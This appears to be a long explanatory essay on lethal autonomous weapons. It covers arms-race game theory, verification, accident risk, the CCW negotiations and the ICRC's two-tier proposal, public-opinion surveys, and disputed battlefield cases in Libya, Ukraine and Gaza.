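The signatories of the 2015 letter claimed that if any major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable", and that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Altmann and Sauer gave the fullest account of why an arms race would follow. A remotely piloted aircraft has to send pictures to its operator and wait for an order. An aircraft that can attack without an order avoids this delay and will usually shoot first. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the human operator, and a stronger one if it suspects that the other side has already done so.

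The trap appears in a simple game where states A and B each choose whether to keep a person in the loop. The numbers are invented and only rank the outcomes, with A's result first.

| | B keeps the human | B removes the human |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the human** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A removes the human** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps people in control of its weapons, A gets 4 by removing people from control of its own and 3 by keeping them. If B removes them, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by keeping them. A therefore does better by removing people whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 1, when each would have got 3 if both had kept people in control.

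It isn't obvious that states are playing this game. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines lethal authority except where events move faster than people can react, as in cyber warfare. He added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. In the table, A removes the human even if B never does, whereas the state Work described would rather keep its people in the loop as long as its rival does too.

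Replacing the 4s with 2s represents that preference. The change is reasonable because a weapon that may malfunction and fire on its own side is less of an advantage. A then does best to keep the human if B does, since 3 is more than 2, and to remove the human if B does. Either outcome can last, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should keep the human if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

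In the second version, verification only has to raise each side's confidence that the other is honest above one half, so inspectors or even a credible exchange of information could be enough. In the original version, A wants to cheat even when it is sure that B is honest, so inspectors have to make cheating worse for A than honesty. Suppose that they catch a cheat with probability *p* before A benefits, and that B then removes its own people, which leaves A with 1. Cheating is worth 4 − 3*p* on average and honesty is worth 3, so A stays honest if *p* is more than one third. If undetected cheating were worth 6 instead of 4, inspectors would need to catch more than three cheats in five.

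Whether inspectors could reach such odds depends on what they have to find. A fighter drone that needs human permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove that requirement after the inspectors leave. For that kind of cheating, *p* may be close to zero. Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous weapons need no ores or centrifuges, and that much of the technology comes from civilian industry, which leaves few points at which to stop it.

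Russell wanted inspectors to look for mass production instead. His model was the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which chemical companies must check who their customers are and report large orders. Many poisons are easy to make, he argued, but nobody mass-produces them. A factory that makes a million small armed drones is at least a physical thing that inspectors can find. This argument is less convincing now than it was in 2017, because armies buy huge numbers of small drones and fly them by hand, so a factory that an inspector finds today is probably legal.

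In late 2019 supporters and opponents of a ban met at the Boston home of Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. One compromise they considered was a minimum size for autonomous weapons. States had done something similar in 1868, when the St Petersburg Declaration banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. A minimum size would rule out swarms of small drones that hunt people but leave the major powers their autonomous submarines and jets. Inspectors could also check a drone's weight much more easily than its software. Russell thought such a rule would be better than nothing, but feared that manufacturers would keep pushing for lighter weapons and that states would in effect have accepted machines that decide whom to kill.

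### War at machine speed

Scharre was unconvinced by the argument about mass killing, but he thought autonomous weapons could cause a disaster by accident. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) sets aside law and ethics, assumes that the weapon works properly in most conditions, and asks how much damage it could do when it fails. He says this depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is and how long people take to correct the failure.

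If a faulty air-defence battery launches a missile every ten seconds and its crew needs a minute to understand the problem and shut it down, it launches six missiles. A battery that waits for approval before each shot launches one at most, provided that the person notices the mistake, which the captain of the Vincennes did not. If an army has fifty autonomous batteries running the same software, they may all make the same mistake in the same conditions and launch 300 missiles in that minute, whereas fifty tired officers will make different mistakes at different times. Scharre called the result "mass fratricide" when the targets are friendly forces. Hackers could also cause such a failure deliberately. He thought that better testing would make these failures rarer, but he accepted Perrow's view that complex, fast systems will fail eventually, and concluded that armies should keep a person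 in the loop as a fail-safe whenever they can.

The danger Scharre feared gives armies a selfish reason to be careful. Altmann and Sauer worried that rivalry would override that reason, and that the failure would then involve two armies instead of one. They borrowed the idea of crisis stability from the Cold War. Weapons are destabilising if, in a crisis, they give each side a reason to attack before anyone has time to collect reliable information. Forces that win by reacting faster are destabilising in this sense.

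In one scenario, armed drones patrol both sides of a disputed border, each programmed to return fire within a fraction of a second. One mistakes a flash of sunlight for a launch and fires. The drone it hit has already shared its data, so its neighbours fire back, and the first side's drones correctly report that they are under attack. Within a minute, each side has real losses and a record that seems to show the other as the aggressor, although only the first drone made an error. Testing would probably not have revealed the danger, because each army can test its own software but not the enemy's, and the exchange depends on how the two interact. Russell added that a drone with predictable tactics would lose, so designers will make their drones adapt in combat, which makes their behaviour even harder to foresee.

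Both Russell and Scharre compared this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a mutual fund's program began selling about $4 billion of futures contracts into an unsettled American market. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and almost immediately sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Although each program was doing more or less what its owner had set it to do, the Dow Jones index fell some 600 points in five minutes, then regained most of that within about twenty.

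The comparison is good evidence that competing programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted, faster than people can follow. But it fails in several ways, some of which strengthen the warning about war and some of which weaken it. The slide stopped when the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators have installed circuit breakers, which suspend a stock when its price moves too fast, but that battlefields have nothing similar. No authority above both armies has the power to pause them, and the deaths they cause can't be reversed.

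On the other hand, programs can trade for as long as a market is open, while drones run out of ammunition and missiles take minutes to arrive. Machines could start a battle without anyone's consent, but political leaders would probably still have to decide to turn it into a war. Leaders have often decided not to, as after the destruction of Iran Air 655, which did not lead to open war between Iran and the United States. But they would have to choose under pressure, with soldiers dead and no way to prove that the battle had been an accident. Rival states have some equivalents of circuit breakers, such as hotlines and the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea. These rely on people talking to each other, which is too slow to help until after the shooting.

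### Whether the cause deserved priority

Some people who worry about AI catastrophe expect the worst danger to come from systems far more capable than a drone, so they were unsure whether to work on weapons. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued around 2020 that they should. He made the case on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time. In one heading, he called lethal autonomous weapons systems an early test for AGI safety, arms-race avoidance and governance. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

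On this view, the weapons matter because they could kill very large numbers of people and because limiting them would be practice for limiting dangerous AI. To avoid a race to build dangerous AI, states will have to agree on a limit, check one another's compliance and hold back while a rival might be cheating. If they can't do that for drones, which are fairly simple machines, they are unlikely to do it for something more valuable and harder to define. Tallinn had given governments a more immediate reason to limit the weapons in 2018, when he told Gizmodo that by developing them the military powers might end up handing their power to "non-state actors and fringe groups".

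A critic on the forum wrote that three years after "Slaughterbots", nobody seemed to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or not so useful. The critic also rejected the moral part of the case, arguing that the hard choices designers of autonomous weapons face are not in themselves a reason to abstain, and that those who want a ban should have to show that the weapons would behave worse than the alternatives. It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on whoever builds a new way of killing people, since the law already requires states to review new weapons before using them. Still, the critic was right that a ban has drawbacks. If Arkin is correct that robots could obey the law better than frightened soldiers do, a ban that keeps the more careful armies from using them will lead to more civilian deaths.

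Russell had answered Arkin in 2016, arguing that the claim that robots will save lives assumes armies will use them on the same occasions, and against the same people, as they now use soldiers. He compared this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they would once have thrown spears. He also found it inconsistent to argue that robots would do better because the trained soldiers of civilised countries break the law so often, and then to trust dictators and terrorists to use their robots lawfully. Russell's argument is convincing for small drones that hunt people, but much less so for weapons that attack tanks or submarines, because few civilians would be nearby. Russell more or less accepted this, and told Crowder that a treaty might ban only antipersonnel weapons and allow autonomy in submarine warfare and air combat.

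Other sceptics doubted that a ban was achievable. The political scientist Robert Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, replied to Russell that major powers will not give up an important military technology, and proposed that they try to stop it from spreading instead. Russell's favourite counterexample was biological weapons. American scientists warned President Johnson in 1966 that these could become cheap weapons of mass extermination. Three years later President Nixon gave them up without waiting for a treaty, because he had concluded that they would make the United States less secure. But the United States had a large nuclear arsenal and hardly needed biological weapons, whereas Work and his colleagues thought that AI and robotics would keep American forces ahead. Trager's alternative would also be difficult, because Altmann and Sauer found few choke points, and this scarcity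 would hamper export controls as much as a ban.

Russell told Crowder in 2017 that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even. After his 2015 talk in Geneva, he found that he was very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not at all popular with the Americans and the British. If autonomous weapons were a test of whether rival states could restrain themselves, the early results were poor. But those results may be a weaker guide to advanced AI than Aguirre's heading implies. Almost anyone can buy drone parts, but training the most capable AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so governments would have far fewer places to inspect.

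## 2014 to 2023: States move from a ban to a two-tier proposal

When governments first met in Geneva in May 2014 to discuss autonomous weapons, campaigners were asking them for a ban. By 2022 most participating states could accept a different starting point, a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the rest. They had still not agreed to put it in a treaty, partly because of the rules of the forum where they met.

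### How the CCW works

The CCW, which opened for signature in 1981, has separate protocols for different kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. One restricts incendiary weapons. In 1995, states added another that bans blinding lasers, before armies had put them into general use. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wanted to add a sixth protocol.

The parties meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference every five years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 to the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite the group's name, any party can send a delegation, and campaigners and the Red Cross also attend.

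The Group works by consensus, so it can adopt a report only if no party objects, and a text that almost every party supports can easily fail. If each of the 125 parties the treaty had in 2021 had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the rest, the chance that none objected would be about 28 per cent (0.99^125). Real objections are not random, so this figure is only illustrative.

*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin wrote for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes how this worked in the 2019 talks. Almost every state wanted the Group to meet for 30 days over the next two years. Only Russia held out for 20, citing the treaty's poor finances, and the parties settled on 10 days in 2020 and between 10 and 20 in 2021. The United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from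 the Group's report, although most states used the term.

A serious argument for consensus is that a treaty made without it could leave out the United States, Russia and China, whose armies are the most able to build autonomous weapons. None of the three has joined the treaties on landmines or cluster bombs, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

### The guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states must review new weapons for legality. States should also assess risks during development and consider the danger that terrorists will acquire the weapons or hackers will interfere with them. The parties also agreed that states should protect civilian technology and avoid describing machines as if they were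 people, and that the CCW is an appropriate forum.

Article 36 (2019) pointed out that the parties had added only one paragraph to a list of principles the Group had drawn up in 2018, and that France and Germany were now presenting the list as a political declaration. The new paragraph concerned "human–machine interaction", the phrase delegates could accept in place of "control". According to the paragraph, this interaction should ensure that armies use the weapons lawfully, and the amount needed depends on the circumstances and the weapon. That is close to the American argument for "appropriate" judgment. The principles do not prohibit anything that was previously legal.

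They also address Sparrow's responsibility gap only briefly, stating that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This stops a government from blaming its software, but it doesn't specify which person should be held accountable instead.

### What the Red Cross proposed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has long helped prepare new rules in the law of war, had called for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 without saying whether they should be binding. On 12 May 2021, ICRC (2021) recommended a treaty with two prohibitions and additional restrictions.

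The first prohibition covers autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A commander who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike can't limit its effects, and afterwards nobody can explain why the weapon struck that person or object. Lawyers also cannot properly review such a weapon. The ICRC was particularly worried about machine learning, especially in weapons that change their own targeting criteria during use.

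Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, because the user doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when. The rule therefore depends on what "sufficiently" means. Few modern image-recognition systems would pass if an explanation had to trace how a neural network reached its result, but most might if good test results were enough. Scharre told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to turn to the meaning of such terms.

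The second prohibition covers autonomous weapons that target people. The moral reasons are similar to Asaro's and Heyns's earlier arguments about dignity and Human Rights Watch's about compassion. The legal argument starts from the claim that no target profile can capture a person's conduct and intentions, much like the problem Asaro had described. The ICRC added that a person's status can change between launch and strike, for example if a fighter is wounded or surrenders. It cited the ban on anti-personnel landmines as a precedent, since a mine is also set off by its victim. It knew of no other anti-personnel weapon in use that fired autonomously. Sentry guns at some borders could select people, but as far as it knew, an operator still had to authorise the shot.

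For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed a combination of restrictions:

- **Type of target.** States could allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars. A truck may be carrying ammunition at launch and vegetables when the weapon finds it.
- **Duration, area and scale.** Like Article 36, the ICRC thought that a longer or wider search makes the commander's judgment at launch less reliable, and it wanted to limit the number of strikes for the same reason.
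- **Situation.** States could confine the weapons to places without civilians, such as the open sea or a fenced compound. Even a weapon that hits the right vehicle may kill people standing beside it.
- **Supervision.** Someone should be able to see what is happening and switch the weapon off in time, so that the army can meet its duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful.

The ICRC took these restrictions largely from existing practice, much as Horowitz and Scharre had derived their version of human control from familiar weapons. A ship's automatic gun could still shoot down missiles without anyone approving each shot, because it fires at military objects for short periods while the crew watches. A radar-hunting drone could also be lawful over a thinly populated area, though its owners might have to add a way to stop it. The proposal would prohibit an army from letting a weapon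 choose which people to shoot, however well the weapon performs in tests, but it would not ban autonomy altogether or require approval of every strike.

The line between people and objects is not clean, because attacks on objects can also kill people. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* limits its proposed ban to force used against persons "directly as opposed to against objects", so a drone could still attack a tank with four soldiers inside and kill them by the same machine process that would kill a soldier on foot. The ICRC acknowledged that its ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people, and called them most acute when people are the target. The legal argument for separating people from objects is stronger, because a tank remains a military object whatever its crew is thinking. The ban would also cover the swarms Russell feared, which hunt individual people.

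The ICRC went too far when it argued that autonomous weapons weaken precision because their users know less about what they will strike. That is true compared with a guided missile aimed at a target somebody has identified, but a munition that attacks only tanks could well do less harm than an artillery barrage on a wood where tanks may be hiding. The ICRC's objection to the usual comparison between robots and soldiers was more convincing. It argued that people use both autonomous and other weapons, so the fair comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who leave that choice to a machine.

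### What governments wanted, and why

Pakistan had already called for a ban in 2013. Brazil argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons would weaken the idea of accountability. Brazil, Austria and Mexico also argued that ethics requires people to take a direct part in decisions to use force. Austria added that national legal reviews could not produce an international standard, since each state conducts its own.

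A simple ban could cover weapons such as ship-defence guns, which few governments want to give up. In November 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots itself proposed a treaty that combined prohibitions with duties to keep other weapons under meaningful human control. France and Germany suggested banning "fully" autonomous weapons and regulating "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could separate weapons by their degree of autonomy, according to Bruun in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's review of 2021. The ICRC avoided that problem by basing its distinction on predictability and the type of target.

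Supporters of two tiers disagreed about which weapons to prohibit. Argentina and Palestine agreed with the ICRC that the prohibited tier should include weapons that target people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether the ICRC's limits on targets were legally workable, presumably because the law of war lets armies attack enemy soldiers, as well as objects that become military targets through their use. Some states wanted only to restate what the law already forbade. A two-tier treaty of that kind might prohibit nothing new, which helps explain why so many governments could support the phrase "two-tier".

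The United States preferred non-binding norms. It said that nothing in the law of war expressly requires human involvement, and that autonomy could protect civilians by making attacks more accurate. It also thought states should agree on what the rules should say before discussing a treaty. The head of its delegation repeatedly said in 2022 that "form should follow function". This order is sensible, but it also lets a state that doesn't want a treaty postpone discussing one indefinitely.

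Russia, India and Israel considered existing law sufficient. Russia shared the American view that autonomy could make attacks more precise, and argued that autonomy was not a problem in itself because many existing weapons have it. It wanted the Group to discuss only future systems with advanced artificial intelligence. India suggested treating the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, as a key characteristic of the weapons under discussion, which would have excluded most of the autonomous weapons armies were using. Israel and Russia insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the Group's subject, while most states wanted to drop it because using a non-lethal weapon can also break the law.

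China said it wanted a ban, but only on a narrow class of weapons. In 2016 it had argued that existing law left a gap and had pointed to the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. Its 2022 working paper called an autonomous weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, operated without human control throughout its task, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. An army has little use for a weapon that it can neither stop nor aim, so China would give up almost nothing under such a ban. The ban would not cover a small drone that uses facial recognition to hunt people, for example, if the drone had an off switch.

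The differences show up when the positions are applied to two weapons.

| Position | Drone that hunts radars at sea | Drone that hunts armed people |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| ICRC's two tiers | Allowed within limits | Prohibited |
| Non-binding norms (United States) | Allowed after testing and legal review | Allowed if the use is lawful |
| Existing law (Russia, India, Israel) | Allowed if the use is lawful | Allowed if the use is lawful |
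| China's definition | Allowed | Allowed unless it has all five characteristics |

### The failure of December 2021

The Group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, to prepare recommendations for that December's Review Conference. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, drafted a report that proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. He also proposed that the Group "negotiate an instrument" in 2022. According to Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), a few states had both proposals removed on the last day, 8 December.

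The conference ended nine days later with an agreement to hold ten more days of talks in 2022. The Group could consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Experts told Klare that this was not a mandate for serious work on a treaty (*Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, 2022). Switzerland's ambassador warned that technology might overtake the discussions (Al Arabiya, *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021).

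Accounts differ about who was responsible. The campaign named the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, added Israel, and The Japan Times (2021) named Japan alongside the United States. In *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a later SIPRI chapter with the same title as Bruun's, Boulanin attributed much of the Group's failure to Russia, India and Cuba. These accounts may all be partly right, because negotiators who work by consensus take no vote, and a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet while another blocks it.

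Brazil, Chile and Mexico said after the conference that they would consider negotiating elsewhere. One possibility was the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a text.

### New routes in 2022 and 2023

The Group's first meeting of 2022 opened less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia wanted to postpone it, complaining that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Delegates spent two of the five days arguing about whether they could meet, and the chair then made the session informal so that they could discuss proposals. In July, Russia, Cuba and India again spent much of the time on procedure. The final report recommended little more than that the Group "intensify" its work.

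Boulanin nevertheless found that governments had moved closer together. Even the United States and its partners, who had submitted a paper on good practices, accepted that their ideas could be compatible with the two-tier approach. In May 2023 the Group agreed that states should limit these weapons' targets and the duration and scope of their operations, and should train the operators. These measures closely resemble the ICRC's list, but they include no numbers and have no legal force. In November the parties told the Group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which led to the rolling text of the following years.

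In February 2023, the United States launched its own initiative in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 40 states had joined by the end of November, but not Russia or China. The declaration covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. States that join promise legal reviews, realistic testing, training against automation bias, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration can spread careful practices among armies much faster than a treaty could, but it prohibits no weapons and has no procedure for checking whether states keep their promises. The revised version that states joined in November omitted a clause from the February version on keeping human control over decisions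 to use nuclear weapons.

Austria and other supporters of a treaty went to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons on 22 December 2023. The vote was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China and Israel were among those that abstained. Russia and India argued that the subject belonged in the CCW, where either could have blocked the text alone.

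The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views and write a report. It didn't commit anyone to negotiate, so states could join the majority without supporting a treaty. The United States voted for it while still opposing new binding rules. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had already called that July for a two-tier treaty by 2026.

### Public conscience and what surveys show

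Campaigners also appealed to the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and soldiers under the protection of custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch told the Group in 2019 that autonomous weapons would violate the clause. Lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon illegal by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. It also provides no way to determine what the public conscience dictates.

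Campaigners relied on polls by Ipsos. In the one they published in early 2021, 62 per cent of respondents across 28 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war, 21 per cent supported it and the rest were unsure. The question described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but did not mention what an army would gain by using them or what weapons its enemy had.

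In an experiment that Horowitz published in 2016, Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons to protect American troops. This may trouble anyone who thinks conscience means a settled moral conviction, though people can reasonably change their minds when the stakes change.

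The most detailed comparison between countries comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, who surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite pictures to a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. Respondents also used a seven-point scale to say whether they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The averages for those two items were:

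| Country | Machines should never decide without human control | Autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country. But only the British average was below 4, the middle of the scale, so many people must have endorsed the principle and also accepted a machine that seems to break it. Perhaps they pictured it destroying vehicles, or thought that a commander who sets up a defensive system still controls it. They may also have endorsed the principle because people tend to agree with firmly worded survey statements. The study cannot separate these explanations.

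Jungherr and colleagues then looked for what predicted people's answers. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together. For the autonomous system alone, respondents who were one standard deviation more opposed in principle gave a rating about 0.17 points lower, while those who saw AI as one standard deviation more beneficial to society gave a rating 0.74 points higher. General attitudes to AI therefore predicted the answers much better than the moral objection did, even for the weapon it targets.

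The averages may overstate acceptance, because people with stronger moral objections were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France 28.5 per cent of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. The survey also asked about a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive one to meet more moral opposition. The survey did not include Russia, India or Israel, whose governments were among the main opponents of a treaty.

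## 2020 to 2026: Human supervision on the battlefield and in experiments

In each of the nine countries in the 2026 survey, people agreed on average that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Armies usually answer that a person still decides, but that person may have studied the target for an hour or pressed a button because the software prompted them to. Evidence about which happens comes from recent wars, where much of it is disputed, and from experiments on volunteers who were in no danger.

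### The Kargu-2 in Libya

One paragraph of a 548-page report by a panel of experts on breaches of the arms embargo on Libya (United Nations, 2021) describes how government forces, with Turkish help, drove back the army of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. The panel wrote that government forces "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys with remotely piloted aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

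The passage describes no particular attack by a Kargu-2 and identifies no victim, so it does not fully support the claim by some news outlets that this was the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. Because of the word "or", it is unclear which weapon hit which convoy, and "remotely engaged" suggests that operators carried out at least some of the attacks. The panel mentioned "significant casualties" in the next paragraph, but it was referring to Haftar's air-defence systems.

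The ability to attack without a link is also consistent with two different events. An operator may have selected a truck on the screen, lost the signal and left the drone to finish its dive, which would be a semi-autonomous attack under the Pentagon's definition. Or the drone may have taken off without a target and found one itself, as "find" implies. Just Security reports that the manufacturer, STM, disputes that the Kargu-2 is fully autonomous and says a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, but its account of how the drone is supposed to work is consistent with everything the panel observed.

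The Kargu-2 may have chosen its own targets in Libya, but the panel did not show that it did. The wreckage would look the same either way, so investigators would need the drone's settings and mission records to find out. The panel also listed a Harpy, a drone that certainly selects its own targets, among the weapons supplied to the government's side. The Harpy caused no comparable alarm, presumably because it attacks radars.

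### Jamming and the last seconds of an attack in Ukraine

Drones in the war in Ukraine routinely lose their radio link to the pilot. In a 2025 paper for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that manually controlled drones hit their targets 10 to 20 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for drones that could navigate the final approach themselves. At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven manually controlled drones for one hit, but fewer than two with autonomous navigation. The figures are rough because success also depends on the pilot, the weather and how heavily the enemy is jamming. Even half the estimated improvement would explain why both armies want the navigation software.

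The loss of human control in such an attack is fairly small. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and the pilot hands over to the software 500 metres from the target, the software controls the drone for about 18 seconds. A shell fired at a target 20 kilometres away is out of the gunner's control for longer than that. Unlike a shell, the software may lose its lock and switch to a similar object nearby, but a person has still chosen the vehicle and seen its surroundings moments before.

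The same incentive applies earlier in the flight. If jamming starts five kilometres from the front, a drone that can fly itself for only the last 500 metres will never get close enough. Engineers can then program it to navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and after that to search for a target when it arrives. Each addition solves a military problem, but the second means that a person no longer chooses the target. Both armies also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed by radio. The pilot keeps control until impact, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

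In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers parked on airfields far from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. According to Just Security, operators manually selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust course after losing the signal, identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. A person therefore selected the group of aircraft, while the software could influence which one a drone hit and where.

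Spiderweb was about as favourable a case for autonomy as war provides. Bombers are large, distinctively shaped and military by nature, and these were parked on military airfields. A drone that lost its link and hit the bomber next to the intended one would still have hit a lawful target. The operation shows that an attack can combine human selection with a good deal of automation, but not that the same software would be safe over a town, where the object next to the intended target may be a civilian bus.

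Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is the more difficult case. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and Ukraine has good evidence of its cameras and computers because it can examine drones that crash. But this hardware only shows what the drone can do, and a Russian crew may have marked the target before launch. Ukraine also has reasons to make its enemy's weapons sound lawless. The claim is quite plausible and more specific than the one about Libya, but outsiders still have no documented attack where they can show that nobody chose the target.

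### Lavender and the Israeli military's reply

In Gaza, people approved the attacks, but how much their approval meant is disputed. In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, Abraham (2024) described a program, Lavender, that marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

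These officers said the army let them adopt the program's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One said they usually spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. They did this although the army knew the program made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

In Fortune, *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarised further allegations by the same sources, but the magazine could not verify them. According to the sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and its training data included some civil defence workers. They also said the army tended to bomb marked people in their homes and accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 bystanders for a junior militant.

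The Israeli military denied most of this. It told the Guardian that it had no AI system for identifying militants or predicting who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives required analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

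OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the Israeli military said it was using an AI system named the Gospel to select many targets in real time, and that this reduced civilian casualties. By then Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in under ten weeks, or over 300 a day. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

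The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. The military describes what its directives require, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did. A database can become a target list in practice if busy people treat it as one. But the denial that any AI system rated people is hard to accept as it stands. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at an Israeli intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology, and reconstructs its method roughly as follows:

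1. Analysts give the program examples of people they already believe belong to an armed group.
2. The program looks through surveillance data for features these people have in common.
3. It scores everyone else by how strongly they share those features.
4. Officers choose the score above which the army can mark a person as a target.

A 2021 book by the unit's commander suggested features such as being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones and addresses often. But many people change address in a war that drives most of the population from their homes. The program also has no reliable examples of innocent people to learn from, because the status of everyone the analysts have not labelled is unknown.

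### What the 10 per cent figure leaves out

A 10 per cent error rate can mean that a program misclassifies 10 per cent of the people it scores, or that 10 per cent of the people it marks as militants are not. Suppose that a program scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 are militants, and classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly. It will mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people, so most of the people it marks will not be militants. Since Lavender reportedly marked at most 37,000 people, its 10 per cent presumably refers to mistakes among those it marked, which would still be about 3,700 people. Checking only that a target is male would remove the women marked by mistake, but none of the men marked by mistake.

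The figure also leaves out bystanders. If an army bombs 100 people at home, ten of them misidentified, and each bomb also kills two relatives or neighbours, 200 bystanders die. Of these, 180 die in strikes on people the program identified correctly, so a perfect identity check would have saved only 20. If the sources are right about how many bystander deaths were permitted, that human policy probably mattered more than the software's mistakes.

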